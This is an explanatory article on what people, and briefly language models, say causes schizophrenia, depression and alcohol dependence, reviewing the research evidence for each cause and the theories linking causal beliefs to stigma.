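# What people and language models say causes mental illness, and how those explanations relate to stigma

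## Background: the causes people are asked about and what stigma means

A causal attribution is a belief about what caused a condition or behaviour. People attribute mental illness to brain chemistry, heredity, upbringing, stress, bad character or God's will, and often to several of these at once. Psychologists and sociologists study these beliefs mainly because they are connected to stigma, the prejudice and discrimination that attach to a devalued condition. From the 1990s on, American health agencies and advocacy groups promoted biological explanations, hoping the public would stop blaming people for being ill. According to the review *Biogenetic Explanations of Mental Disorder*, these explanations may reduce blame, but they also increase pessimism, avoidance and the belief that people with mental illness are dangerous. More recently, researchers have put the same survey questions to language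 models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

Much of the evidence comes from vignettes, short descriptions of a fictitious person's behaviour. In *Cross‐cultural differences in depression between White British and South Asians*, Birtel and Mitchell (2022) gave 137 people in the United Kingdom a vignette about Dev, who has had more than five symptoms of major depression for about a month. (The American diagnostic manual, the DSM, lists nine symptoms, such as low mood, loss of interest and disturbed sleep, and requires five for a diagnosis.) They asked participants how likely it was that Dev was experiencing a mental illness, and how likely each of six causes was. They also asked how likely Dev was to do something violent towards other people, and how willing participants would be to move next door to Dev or spend an evening with Dev. Research on causes and stigma largely consists of comparing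 people's answers about causes with their answers about violence and social contact.

### The vignette method

Birtel and Mitchell adapted their questions from American work. The main American source is the US National Stigma Studies, a set of questions in the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of adults. *Trends in Public Stigma of Mental Illness in the US, 1996-2018* (Pescosolido, Halpern-Manners and colleagues, 2021) analysed three waves of these studies, with 1,444 face-to-face interviews in 1996, 1,522 in 2006 and 1,173 in 2018.

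The interviewer reads each respondent one vignette, hands over a card with the text and then asks the questions. Three vignettes describe behaviour that meets the DSM criteria for schizophrenia, major depression or alcohol dependence. The fourth, the daily troubles control, describes ordinary worries that don't meet the criteria for any diagnosis. (The 1996 wave also covered a fourth disorder, which the comparisons over time leave out.) Researchers need the control to tell whether respondents attribute depression specifically to brain chemistry or attribute any kind of unhappiness to it. A substantial minority did give the daily troubles a biological cause.

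Each respondent gets a randomly chosen vignette. The character's gender, ethnicity (African American, Hispanic or White) and education (up to eighth grade, high school or college) also vary at random. If respondents react differently to the schizophrenia and depression vignettes, the difference should be due to the behaviour described, because the characters are otherwise alike on average.

The vignettes never name the diagnosis, because naming it would prevent the interviewer from finding out whether respondents recognise the disorder themselves. A plain description also gives respondents less of a cue to say what they think is socially acceptable about the mentally ill. The label itself can also change how people respond. Link and Phelan's *On Stigma and its Public Health Implications* describes a 1987 experiment in which Link and colleagues used the label "former mental patient" in a random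 half of their vignettes and "former back-pain patient" in the other half. Participants who believed that mental patients in general are dangerous were more inclined to reject the person labelled a former mental patient, but this belief made no difference to their response to the back-pain patient.

Mannarini and Rossi (2019), in *Assessing Mental Illness Stigma*, give another reason to use vignettes. Questions about "mental illness" in general group together disorders that the public sees very differently, while a vignette limits the answer to one of them.

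These surveys collect attitudes, which can mislead in both directions. Mannarini and Rossi warn that respondents may hide a prejudice they know to be unwelcome. Pescosolido, Martin, Long and colleagues (2010), in *“A Disease Like Any Other”?*, cite studies in which people voiced more hostility than they were willing to act on. The surveys alone cannot show which error is larger.

### The cause items and how they group

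Two of the General Social Survey's questions are about recognition. Interviewers ask how likely it is that the person is experiencing "a mental illness", and how likely it is that this is "the normal ups and downs of life". For separate questions about causes, they ask "how likely is it that NAME's situation might be caused by" a given cause, and the respondent picks very likely, somewhat likely, not very likely or not at all likely. Three of the causes are God's will (*godswill*, a variable name from the data files), "a chemical imbalance in the brain" (*imbalnce*) and "a genetic or inherited problem" (*genetics*). Interviewers asked about these three in 1996, 2006, 2018 and 2024. They also ask about the person's own bad character and, in another item, the way the person was raised.

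The General Social Survey also has a *stresses* item, on "stressful circumstances in his/her life", which the 2010 and 2021 papers leave out of the causes they track. This omission is unfortunate because *Public conceptions of mental illness* (1999), an analysis of the first wave, found that most respondents combined stressful circumstances with biological and genetic factors.

Respondents rate every item separately and may endorse as many as they like. The combinations are often coherent. Someone who thinks that stress upsets the brain chemistry of people who inherited a vulnerability, for example, will rate stress, brain chemistry and genetics all as likely causes. The recognition items overlap as well. In 2006, 72% of those who heard the depression vignette thought a mental illness likely and 67% thought normal ups and downs likely, so at least 39% thought both likely. A rise in one explanation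 therefore does not imply a fall in another. Between 1996 and 2006, Americans became more likely to attribute alcohol dependence to genetics and also more likely to attribute it to bad character.

The items fall into five groups. The table shows the American wording next to the longer list in *The Singaporean public beliefs about the causes of mental illness*, a survey that took its ten items from the researchers Reavley and Jorm.

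| Group | American items | Singaporean items |
|---|---|---|
| Biogenetic | Chemical imbalance in the brain; genetic or inherited problem | Inherited or genetic; virus or other infection; allergy or reaction |
| Moral | Own bad character | Weak character |
| Spiritual | God's will | Spirit possession, supernatural causes or black magic |
| Family | The way the person was raised | Childhood problems such as abuse, loss of parents or a broken home |
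| Social | Stressful circumstances | Everyday problems; a recent death; a recent traumatic event |

The items fit these rows only roughly. The tenth Singaporean item, "being a nervous person", describes a temperament and doesn't clearly belong in any row, and the Singaporean list has no item about chemical imbalance. Items in the same row can also express quite different beliefs. A devout respondent might see God's will in everything that happens and still find the idea of spirit possession absurd.

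Other researchers group the causes differently. Birtel and Mitchell combine upbringing and stress into one "psychosocial" group. Pescosolido and colleagues classify bad character, God's will, upbringing and the ups and downs of life as moral or social explanations, in contrast to the "scientific" explanations of chemistry and genes. This broad group is awkward for studying blame because its causes place blame on different people. Bad character implies that the person in the vignette is to blame and upbringing implies that the parents are, while God's will and the ups and downs of life may not imply that anyone is.

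Both American papers count "very likely" and "somewhat likely" as endorsement of a cause, so a respondent who is sure about genes is counted the same way as one who thinks them possible. The 2010 paper also combines answers into a measure called the "neurobiological conception", which requires a respondent both to call the situation a mental illness and to choose brain chemistry or genes as a cause. It therefore excludes someone who blames brain chemistry for what they regard as normal sadness.

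### What stigma means

Most definitions of stigma go back to the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1963 called it an attribute that is "deeply discrediting". Goffman also advised studying relationships more than attributes, but Link and Phelan point out that later researchers often treated stigma as something in the person rather than a tag that other people attach. In Link and Phelan's own account, stigma exists when several things happen together: people pick out and label a difference, link the label to undesirable traits, and separate "us" from "them", and the labelled people lose status and suffer discrimination.

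Everyday language reflects the separation. People say that someone "has" cancer or the flu, but that someone "is" a schizophrenic. Link and Phelan add that stigma depends on power. Patients in a psychiatric programme may label some of the staff "pill pushers", think them cold and arrogant and avoid them, but the staff do not lose jobs or housing as a result, so they are not a stigmatised group.

Surveys measure only part of stigma. Low spending on schizophrenia research, or a clinic in a neighbourhood with high crime and poor medical care, harms patients regardless of what individual respondents believe. Vignette studies mostly measure public stigma, the negative beliefs, feelings and behaviour of the general population. *Self-Stigma Among People With Mental Health Problems* uses a common division of public stigma into stereotypes (these people are dangerous), prejudice (I am afraid of them)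 and discrimination (I will not hire one).

A different division is more useful for the question of causes. Blame is the judgement that people are responsible for their condition. It depends on controllability, which is how far others think those people could have prevented or changed the condition. *Attitudes and beliefs of the French public about schizophrenia and major depression*, another vignette survey, includes an item on whether the person is responsible for the illness. The American trend papers report no such item, and the closest one they report is bad character.

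Perceived dangerousness is the belief that a person is likely to be violent. The 2010 paper covers violence towards others and towards oneself. The two need to be kept separate because a respondent who expects self-harm may be expressing concern more than fear.

Social distance is unwillingness to have contact with a person. The American interviewers ask about working closely with the person, living next door, spending an evening together, making friends, and having the person marry into the family. The 2021 paper adds living near a group home. Some of these situations involve much closer contact than others, so people who would accept the person as a colleague may still refuse to have them as an in-law.

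Prognostic pessimism is the belief that a condition will last and that recovery is unlikely. The French survey included a similar question, whether the illness is hard to treat. The American trend papers do not measure prognostic pessimism, although it is one of the main things a biological explanation may affect.

*Applying Corrigan's progressive model of self-stigma to people with depression* describes self-stigma as accepting society's stereotypes and applying them to oneself. Researchers cannot measure it with a vignette about a stranger, so they have to ask people who have a mental illness.

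### Why a single stigma score can mislead

An average stigma score can hide opposite changes in its parts. Suppose a questionnaire scores blame, perceived dangerousness and pessimism from 0 to 10 and averages them. One group reads nothing and scores 6, 4 and 5. Another group reads that the condition is genetic and scores 4, 5 and 6. Both groups average 5, so the explanation appears to have no effect, even though blame is 2 points lower in the second group and perceived dangerousness and pessimism are each 1 point higher. A campaign using this explanation would appear to succeed if it measured only blame and to fail if it measured only perceived dangerousness.

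Even scales with nearly the same purpose can give different results. Birtel and Mitchell measured participants' willingness to be close to Dev and their desire for distance from people with depression in general. If both scales measured the same attitude, their scores would have a strong negative correlation. The correlation was −0.27 among the 91 White British participants and −0.22 among the 46 South Asians, and a correlation that weak could easily arise by chance in the smaller group. People seem to judge Dev rather differently from "people with depression".

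Some researchers count the explanation itself as stigma. In 2021, Pescosolido and colleagues listed causal attributions among their measures of stigma, alongside dangerousness and social distance. By that definition, stigma falls when the public stops citing bad character as a cause, even if it treats no one better. The 2010 paper separates causes from "public stigma", which covers only dangerousness and social distance. Testing whether beliefs about causes go with rejection requires this separation, because otherwise the two are partly linked by definition. The 2010 paper also counts "don't know" answers about social distance as willing, while the 2021 paper counts them as unwilling, so their percentages may differ even for the same interviews.

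### The dispute over "an illness like any other"

The biological message had powerful backers in the United States. Congress named the 1990s the Decade of the Brain. In 1999 the Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, called scientific research "a potent weapon against stigma". The advocacy group NAMI taught the public about the biology of mental illness through its Campaign to End Discrimination. Drug advertising spread a similar message with far more money. In 2000 the advertising for one antidepressant, Paxil, cost over $92 million.

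Campaigners reasoned that people punish others for behavior they think is chosen. They argued that someone whose symptoms come from a brain disorder did not choose them and deserves treatment. This message was meant to replace older theories that attributed mental illness to moral weakness or failings in the family.

Critics reply that the same explanation places a defect inside the person. Mannarini and Rossi say that talk of a brain that works wrongly frightens the public because it suggests someone who may be unaware of what they are doing. The loss of control that excuses the person therefore also makes others afraid. A biological account may also suggest a different kind of human being. The French survey includes two relevant statements, that the person "is different from others" and that we are all sometimes like this and differ only in degree. Hearing "it is a disease" could move someone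 towards either view.

It is also unclear which other illnesses the slogan refers to. Link and Phelan observe that high blood pressure and broken bones carry little social meaning, while psoriasis and incontinence carry a great deal. Nobody doubts that psoriasis is a bodily disease, so a disease can evidently be bodily and still be stigmatized.

The 2010 paper agrees with the critics that relying too heavily on biological causes is "at best ineffective and at worst potentially stigmatizing", though it also found that people who held the biological view were more inclined to recommend treatment. Many campaigners expected the biological view to reduce stigma indirectly, by leading people to seek treatment, which would ease their symptoms, so that neighbours would respond to somebody visibly better. The paper acknowledges that it could not test those last steps, because the person in the American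 vignettes is still unwell and has no history of treatment. Later research that described the person as in treatment or recovery found a small drop in stigma.

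## What research shows about the causes themselves

Campaigners and their critics argued about how biological explanations affect the public. Whether those explanations are true is a separate question, which researchers must answer before they can call a person's or a language model's survey response mistaken. The evidence fits the survey questions imperfectly, because the questions concern one person and nearly all the research compares groups. Nobody can tell from a vignette which influences mattered for the character in it. It seems fairest to read a "likely" cause as one that commonly contributes to the condition, alongside others.

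### Heredity

Most estimates of heritability come from studies of twins. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins share their surroundings to the same degree, any extra resemblance between identical twins comes from the other half of these genes, so doubling it gives the whole genetic contribution. The formula is h² = 2 × (r₁ − r₂), where h² is heritability, r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ is that between fraternal twins. With correlations of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, heritability is 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4, or 40%.

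That 40% describes the differences between people in one population at one time. It doesn't mean that genes cause 40% of any one patient's illness, or that 40% of patients inherited it. Heritability also depends on surroundings. In a country without alcohol, nobody would become dependent on it, so genes that raise the risk elsewhere would make no difference there. Estimates vary even for a single disease. *Alzheimer disease is (sometimes) highly heritable*, a review of published figures, found twin estimates from 37% to 79%, even though most of the studies used the same Swedish register. A heritable condition may still be easy to treat. Short-sightedness, for example, runs strongly in families, but glasses correct it.

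Of the three conditions, schizophrenia has the highest heritability. *Detection of Morphological Abnormalities in Schizophrenia* cites an estimate of 81% from a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results. When one identical twin has schizophrenia, the other also has it in 41% to 65% of pairs, compared with 0% to 28% of fraternal pairs. Many people with the same genes as a twin with schizophrenia therefore never develop the disorder. The twin percentages can be lower than 81% because heritability here refers to an underlying liability, which researchers assume leads to illness only above some threshold.

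The heritability of depression is about 37%, according to *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations implicating cell types* (2025). For alcohol use disorder, which now includes alcohol dependence, *Genetics of substance use disorders* gives a range of 50% to 64%, with a meta-analysis estimate of about 50%. Genes seem to matter less for whether someone starts drinking, which has an estimated heritability of 30% to 40%.

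All these figures could be too high if families and friends treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones. *Why Do Some People Drink Too Much?*, a review from 2000, notes that newer studies collect data on the twins' environments to correct for this. In *Mapping the heritability of disease*, Auning, Trabjerg and colleagues (2026) used Danish health registers. The registers don't record which twins are identical, so the researchers compared same-sex twins with opposite-sex twins, who must be fraternal. Because only about 45% of the same-sex pairs were identical, they divided the usual result by that share. Their estimates for psychiatric disorders came close to those from traditional twin studies. A weakness of this method is that two sisters may grow up in more similar circumstances than a sister and a brother.

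Genome-wide association studies compare the DNA of people with and without a condition, at a very large number of points where people commonly differ, to find genetic variants associated with it. The 2025 depression study compared 688,808 people who had major depression with 4.4 million who did not and found 697 associated variants, each with a tiny effect. Researchers can add up a person's variants into a polygenic score, but the scores explained at most 5.8% of the variation in liability to depression among people of European ancestry. If one person with depression and one without were picked at random, the person with depression would have the higher score about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores worked worst for people of African descent.

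Research on the other two conditions has followed the same pattern. Zhou, Kember and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-ancestry study of the genetics of problematic alcohol use*, found 110 variants in data from 1,079,947 people. Some of the best-established variants are in *ADH1B*, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down alcohol, so part of the inherited risk probably has little to do with the brain. According to *Shared genetic variants across substance use disorders implicate common neurobiological pathways*, the significant variants known by April 2026 explained 2.0% of the variance in alcohol use disorder.

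For schizophrenia, *Genetic Variants from Large Cohorts and Familial Studies Implicate Common Mechanisms* describes a study of 76,755 patients that found 287 associated regions of the genome, and *Biological insights into schizophrenia from ancestrally diverse populations* (2026) added more than 100. Rare mutations can have larger effects than common ones. In *Analysis of Rare Coding Variation Identifies New Genetic Contributors to Schizophrenia*, Sealock, Dowd and colleagues (2026) studied 87,959 patients and found strong evidence for 16 genes and weaker evidence for 24 more. Half of these 40 genes are also implicated in developmental delay, autism or bipolar disorder, so even these are not specific to schizophrenia.

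Common variants account for 8.4% of the variation in liability to depression, less than a quarter of what twin studies imply. Auning and colleagues found a similar gap across several psychiatric disorders. Rare variants may explain part of the gap, and overestimates in twin studies may explain another part. Either way, strong evidence supports respondents who think genes are a likely cause of any of the three conditions. The survey's wording, "a genetic or inherited problem", is less accurate, because it suggests one defect that a person either has or lacks.

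### Chemical imbalance

In 1967 the British psychiatrist Alec Coppen proposed that depression might come from a shortage of serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. Nobody could then measure serotonin in a living brain, and much of the evidence was that early antidepressants strengthened its action in animals. Jauhar, Cowen and Browning (2023), in *Fifty years on*, point out that Coppen warned that the drugs might work in a way unrelated to the cause of the illness. *Serotonin and Depression*, a 2005 article on drug advertising, reports that in early tests, lowering people's serotonin did not consistently make them depressed, and raising it with large doses of tryptophan, which the body turns into serotonin, did not relieve depression. The theory nonetheless became widely known in the 1990s with the arrival of the SSRIs, antidepressants that leave more serotonin in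 the gaps between nerve cells.

People arguing about serotonin often treat three claims as one: that serotonin is low in depression, that antidepressants work, and that brain chemistry is involved in depression. Any of these could be true without the others.

In *The serotonin theory of depression*, Moncrieff, Cooper and colleagues (2022) reviewed 17 studies in six areas to examine whether serotonin is low in people with depression. The paper is an umbrella review, meaning a review mainly of earlier reviews.

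| Area of research | What a serotonin shortage should produce | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Serotonin in blood; its breakdown product in spinal fluid | Lower levels in depressed people | No reliable difference; low blood serotonin went with antidepressant use |
| 5-HT1A receptors, which can curb serotonin release | More receptor activity | No difference, or fewer receptors |
| The transporter that clears serotonin away | More of it | Less of it in some brain areas |
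| Drinks that lower tryptophan | Lower mood | No effect in most healthy volunteers |
| The transporter gene | A link with depression | No link in the two largest studies |
| The transporter gene combined with stress | More depression in stressed carriers of one version | No such effect in the two largest studies |

The review found no convincing evidence that lower serotonin causes depression or is associated with it. The reviewers had high confidence in the genetic results and moderate confidence in the results from body fluids. They had very low confidence in the work on serotonin receptors, the serotonin transporter and tryptophan, mostly because the samples were small and many patients had taken antidepressants.

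The best-known reply, *A leaky umbrella has little value* by Jauhar, Arnone and 33 colleagues (2023), concentrated on those weaker areas. It pointed out that most 5-HT1A receptors sit on the cells that receive serotonin, so a patient with fewer of them might have weaker serotonin signalling, the opposite of what the review inferred. It also objected to the review's use of its own grading system, and cited a meta-analysis in which blood tryptophan was 0.84 standard deviations lower in unmedicated depressed people than in healthy people. *Is the serotonin hypothesis/theory of depression still relevant?* criticised the way the review mixed different types of study.

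Their most important evidence concerned people who had recovered from depression and were taking no antidepressants. When researchers lowered these people's tryptophan, their mood fell by 1.9 standard deviations, or about 1.1 without one outlying study. Jauhar and colleagues said the review had omitted this result. The figure is in the review's main table, but the accompanying text mentions only "slightly greater mood reduction", which understates it. The result is hard to dismiss, though it comes from few participants. It suggests that a drop in serotonin can bring symptoms back in people who have been depressed, but it can't show that a shortage made them ill in the first place.

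In *Contradictory responses to our review of serotonin and depression*, Moncrieff (2023) answered that the criticisms, even if all correct, would not establish a link between low serotonin and depression. In the subtitle of their formal reply, *The serotonin hypothesis of depression*, Moncrieff, Cooper and colleagues (2023) ask whether the theory is "both long discarded and still supported?" To a large extent it is, because the critics reject one version and defend another. *Fifty years on* accepts that low serotonin is neither necessary nor sufficient for depression, but maintains that patients' serotonin systems are abnormal in some respects. The genetic results don't settle whether they are, because hundreds of variants are involved in depression and a null result for one gene reveals little about the rest of the serotonin system.

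Later work has not revived the simple theory that a serotonin deficit causes depression. In a study described in *New support for a serotonin deficit in depression*, David Erritzoe and colleagues scanned 17 patients and 20 healthy people after a dose of amphetamine, which makes nerve cells release serotonin. The patients appeared to release less serotonin, but some of them had Parkinson's disease, and the two groups were not matched for age. *Rethinking Serotonin in Depression*, a June 2026 editorial, recommends retiring the serotonin-deficit account. It also notes that doctors don't measure serotonin before prescribing because the available tests correlate poorly with symptoms.

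Clinical trials are the way to test whether antidepressants work. *Fifty years on* cites evidence that SSRIs help a significant number of people, though not all. Moncrieff's team suggests that the apparent benefit could come from an amplified placebo effect or a general blunting of emotion. Either view could be right even if serotonin was never low, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. Even so, the 2023 reply to the umbrella review ends by arguing that the efficacy of SSRIs "lends credibility" to a role for serotonin, though three of its authors had endorsed Coppen's warning three months earlier.

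Brain chemistry is almost certainly involved in depression, since it is involved in every mood. In the 2025 depression study, the genes that antidepressants act on were over-represented among the associations, and the strongest result for any single gene was for a dopamine receptor. In schizophrenia, imaging studies have found that people with acute psychotic symptoms release more dopamine than others after a dose of amphetamine. Research has also linked genes involved in dopamine and GABA signalling to alcohol and other addictions. But "imbalance" implies that the patient has departed from a normal level, and nobody has shown that such a departure usually starts any of the three conditions. The survey item doesn't name a chemical, so a "likely" answer could reflect anything from the discredited serotonin theory to a vague and defensible belief that the brain matters.

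### Upbringing, poverty and stress

Adults who were maltreated as children have more mental health problems than other adults, but they also tend to differ in their genes and family circumstances. *Childhood maltreatment and mental health problems* pooled 34 studies, with 54,646 participants, that tried to remove such differences, for instance by comparing twins when only one had been maltreated. The gap in mental health was 0.56 standard deviations before adjustment and 0.31 afterwards. Nearly half of the apparent effect therefore came from other differences between the groups, but a small effect remained, and it was similar across psychiatric disorders.

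Research gives much less support to the idea that cold mothers cause schizophrenia. The psychoanalyst Frieda Fromm-Reichmann wrote of the "schizophrenogenic mother" in 1948, and for decades some clinicians blamed mothers for their children's psychosis. They relied mostly on impressions of families in which a child was already ill. A parent in such a family may seem anxious or distant because of the child's illness, or because of genes they share. Twin research also casts doubt on the idea. Kringlen and Cramer studied identical twins of whom only one had schizophrenia, and found no significant difference in risk between the ill twins' children and the well twins' children. Such pairs are rare, so the study could have missed a modest difference, but the risk evidently doesn't require growing up with an ill parent.

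Parenting in general is harder to assess. The Australian twin study reported in *Why Do Some People Drink Too Much?* attributed about two-thirds of the risk of alcoholism to genes and the rest to experiences the twins did not share. On that estimate, influences that affect siblings alike, such as a strict or lenient household, can explain little of the risk, but parents treating one child worse than another could explain more, as could friends, partners and luck.

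It is difficult to tell whether poverty and stress cause mental illness or result from it. Depression can lead to job loss and divorce, and schizophrenia often reduces a person's income before it is diagnosed. But there is good evidence that hardship is also a cause of depression. Trials that gave money to randomly chosen poor households have found small improvements in mental health, and depression often follows events that people did not bring on themselves, such as a bereavement. The negative findings on the serotonin transporter gene don't count against this. Those studies tested whether stress does more harm to people with one version of the gene, and stress could harm everyone equally.

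### Bad character and God's will

The phrase "bad character" both describes a person and judges them. Researchers can measure impulsiveness and test whether impulsive people are more likely to become dependent on alcohol, but finding such a link would not show that impulsive people are bad. And if the only evidence of someone's bad character is that they drink too much, using their character to explain the drinking is circular. People who agree on all the facts about genes and circumstances can still reasonably disagree about how responsible a drinker is for drinking, because that is a moral question that a larger genetic study wouldn't resolve.

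God's will is untestable for another reason. Someone who believes that God governs everything can accept all the evidence above and regard genes and hardship as the means God uses. Narrower religious claims are sometimes testable. For example, if spirits caused psychosis and a ritual drove them out, patients who had the ritual should recover more often than similar patients who didn't. No such prediction follows from the American item, so anyone scoring answers from people or language models can't mark "likely" as a factual error.

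The table shows whether research supports the answer "likely" for each American survey item about causes. "Contested" means either that researchers openly disagree or that the evidence is too thin to decide.

| Cause item | Schizophrenia | Depression | Alcohol dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic or inherited problem | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Chemical imbalance in the brain | Contested | Unsupported if it means low serotonin; otherwise contested | Contested |
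| The way the person was raised | Unsupported for cold mothers; contested for maltreatment | Supported for maltreatment | Supported for maltreatment; contested for ordinary parenting |
| Stressful circumstances | Contested | Supported | Contested |
| Own bad character | Outside scientific test | Outside scientific test | Outside scientific test |
| God's will | Outside scientific test | Outside scientific test | Outside scientific test |

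## Theories of why a causal explanation changes stigma

An explanation can change how people treat someone even if it is false. Psychologists have mainly used two theories to predict this change. Attribution theory, which informed the campaigns for biological explanations, focuses on whether the person could have prevented the problem. Critics of those campaigns often cite essentialism, which is about whether the person seems to be a different kind of human being. The two theories disagree most about genetic explanations.

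### Attribution theory

Bernard Weiner, an American psychologist, developed the version of attribution theory that stigma researchers use. *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion* (Weiner, 1985) starts from the reasons people give for success and failure, and describes three properties that all these causes share. Locus is whether the cause lies inside or outside the person, stability is whether it lasts, and controllability is whether someone could have changed it. For example, low aptitude is internal, stable and uncontrollable, while bad luck is external, unstable and uncontrollable.

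Weiner (2018) illustrates the sequence with poverty. An observer learns that someone needs money and, because the event is bad, looks for a cause. An observer who decides the cause is laziness, which the poor person could have controlled, holds that person responsible, feels angry and refuses to help. An observer who decides the cause is illness feels sympathy and helps. The sequence can also end in punishment. Parents may punish a child who fails an exam through lack of effort but comfort one who fails through lack of aptitude.

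Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, treat responsibility as necessary but not sufficient for blame, since a responsible person may have a good excuse. They also found some attribution dimensions represented inside language models.

Weiner cites a 2004 meta-analysis by Rudolph, Weiner and others, which combined 39 studies with more than 8,000 participants. The more controllable people thought a person's need was, the less sympathy (−0.48) and the more anger (0.52) they felt. Sympathy was associated with helping (0.39), but anger was only slightly associated with refusing to help (−0.09). If these figures are the strengths of successive links, multiplying them along each route gives −0.187 through sympathy and −0.047 through anger, a total of about −0.23. Judgments about control therefore have a modest connection with helping, mostly through sympathy.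 A campaign that made people less angry without making them more sympathetic would probably do little to increase helping. Helping also differs from accepting social contact, since someone may donate to a psychiatric charity and still not want a patient as a neighbour.

The stability of a cause affects what people expect to happen next. Weiner imagines two people who are each turned down for a date. One learns that the person they asked has married, and the other learns that the person they asked has the flu. Neither can do anything about it, but the second can still hope. So hopelessness comes from believing that a cause will last, and lack of control alone does not produce it.

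People tend to see a genetic cause as both uncontrollable and lasting, so attribution theory predicts that a genetic explanation will reduce anger but increase pessimism. As Mannarini and Rossi describe it, the reasoning behind the biological campaigns used the theory's claim about control but not its claim about stability. *Attributions and private theories of mental illness among young adults*, an interview study of people seeking psychiatric treatment in Nairobi, adds that belief in a stable cause may discourage people from seeking treatment.

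Yeung and Feldman found the same trade-off when they repeated a 1988 experiment by Weiner and colleagues with 804 Americans online. Participants thought people had less control over the onset of physical conditions than of mental and behavioural ones. They felt more sympathy and less anger about the physical conditions, but also thought these were harder to reverse. These differences were large, each accounting for at least 35% of the variation left after setting aside other factors in the analysis. But physical and mental conditions differ in many ways besides controllability. The effects of controllability itself went in the direction Weiner predicts, though the smallest accounted for only about 3%.

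### Corrigan's addition of danger and fear

Weiner's 2018 article links a dozen emotions to perceived causes, but not fear, which it mentions only in passing as one of many other influences on whether people help. This is a serious gap for schizophrenia, which many people associate with violence, though it may not matter much for poverty or exam results.

In 2000 the psychologist Patrick Corrigan proposed adding beliefs about dangerousness to the attribution model. In his account, a signal that someone is mentally ill, such as a label, a symptom or the person's appearance, brings to mind beliefs about control and danger. These beliefs lead to pity, anger or fear, and the emotion leads people to help or to punish.

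Corrigan and colleagues tested the idea in *An attribution model of public discrimination towards persons with mental illness* (2003) by giving vignettes to 518 community college students in the Midwestern United States. The results supported two routes to rejection. In the first, beliefs about the cause affected how responsible students held the person, which affected their pity and anger, and in turn whether they would help, avoid, segregate or coerce the person. In the second, students who thought the person was dangerous felt more fear and were more inclined to reject them, whether or not they held the person responsible. Fear was an especially strong predictor of support for coercive treatment.

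Someone can therefore regard a patient as entirely blameless and still want the patient locked up. A campaign that persuades the public that nobody chooses schizophrenia acts on blame but may leave perceived danger unchanged. Familiarity might do more, since students who knew more about mental illness from experience were less inclined to discriminate. *Familiarity with and social distance from people who have serious mental illness*, an earlier test with 208 students, also examined the path from familiarity through perceived danger and fear to social distance.

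Both studies surveyed students at one point in time, so they can't establish the order of the steps. A student who already feels uneasy about mental illness may justify that unease by deciding that the person in the vignette is dangerous. The model also doesn't specify which explanations make a person seem dangerous, so it is consistent with a rise in fear after a genetic explanation but doesn't predict one.

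*Justification of Discrimination against People with Mental Illness in Republic of Korea* found that holding people responsible for their illness did not significantly predict discrimination against them. This raises a doubt about the theory that causal explanations change stigma by changing how responsible people are thought to be for their illness. The paper suggests that mental illness may differ from other stigmas in this respect. If people think a patient has no control over the illness, they may also think the patient's behaviour is hard to predict, and so become more afraid.

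### Essentialism

Essentialism is the belief that the members of a group share a fixed inner nature that makes them what they are. It is a reasonable way to think about gold, whose atomic structure explains its colour and weight. People also apply it to races, sexes and psychiatric diagnoses, often without any idea what the inner nature is. They may assume that an expert could find it.

Loughman and Haslam (2018), in *Neuroscientific explanations and the stigma of mental disorder*, describe how essentialist thinking could increase stigma. People who believe that those with schizophrenia have an inner defect that others lack will see them as different in kind, which encourages social distance. If they think the defect is permanent, they will not expect recovery. People who think in essentialist terms are also more inclined to believe stereotypes, so they will tend to believe the familiar one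 that the mentally ill are dangerous and unpredictable.

The predictions about distance and pessimism follow fairly directly from the idea of an essence. The prediction about danger follows only if people already stereotype those with mental illness as dangerous. For example, someone could believe that mathematicians are born with a special kind of brain without being afraid of them.

People seem to readily think of genes as an essence, a tendency the psychologists Dar-Nimrod and Heine call genetic essentialism. Loughman and Haslam write that people commonly see genes as discrete, hidden, fixed and decisive for who a person is. Because genes run in families, the stigma may also spread to relatives who have no symptoms and have done nothing wrong. Cardiff University's *Perceptions of mental illness* notes that a genetic explanation can mark relatives as carriers or as people at risk, and that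 potential partners may worry about passing the condition on to children.

Genetic findings give little support to this view, because no single defect distinguishes people with a mental illness from people without one. Essentialist responses to genetics therefore rest partly on a misunderstanding, which better teaching might reduce.

It is less obvious that people treat the brain as an essence. Many people have read that brains change with experience, and they may see brain chemistry as an intermediate step with causes of its own. Loughman and Haslam point out that people could instead see the brain as more of an essence. People who hear "brain disease" may think of dementia, and people who hear "chemical imbalance" may imagine a permanent defect that drugs can mask but not cure.

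### The mixed-blessings account

In *Biogenetic Explanations of Mental Disorder*, Haslam and Kvaale combined the two theories into what they call the mixed-blessings model. They proposed that a biogenetic explanation leads people to blame patients less, because they conclude that patients cannot control their symptoms. In this model, the explanation also leads people to conclude that patients have a deep and lasting abnormality, and so to keep their distance, expect little recovery and think them dangerous.

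Its main advantage over either theory alone is that it predicts some parts of stigma will fall while others rise, so campaigners and critics could both be right about the part that interested them most.

The account is less settled about fear. Haslam and Kvaale attribute fear mostly to essentialism, but allow that the belief that symptoms are uncontrollable might contribute. Loughman and Haslam develop this second idea into a rival explanation, in which fear has little to do with a fixed essence. Many people regard the brain as the source of free will, so they may take a disordered brain to mean that the person could do anything.

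The difference matters for campaign design. If essentialism causes the fear, a campaign could in principle reduce blame without increasing fear by explaining that genes and brains don't fix a person's future. If loss of control causes the fear, it will be much harder to reduce blame without increasing fear.

An experiment could help distinguish the two explanations by comparing reactions to two men who behave in the same confused and hostile way. One has a high fever that will pass in two days, so he has lost control but has no lasting defect. The other has a genetic disorder. If both men frighten people equally, loss of control is probably the better explanation. If the man with the genetic disorder frightens people much more, that supports essentialism.

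### One vignette with four explanations

*Racial Differences in Stigmatizing Attitudes Toward People With Mental Illness* analysed a survey well suited to comparing the theories. Interviewers described a person with either schizophrenia or major depression and randomly varied whether they called the cause strongly genetic, partly genetic or not genetic.

A wider version of this survey could use only schizophrenia. It would tell every respondent that John hears voices, believes that the neighbours are plotting against him and has stopped seeing friends. One group would hear nothing about the cause, and each of the other groups would hear one extra sentence: John inherited the problem, John has always had a bad character, John's parents raised him badly, or it is God's will.

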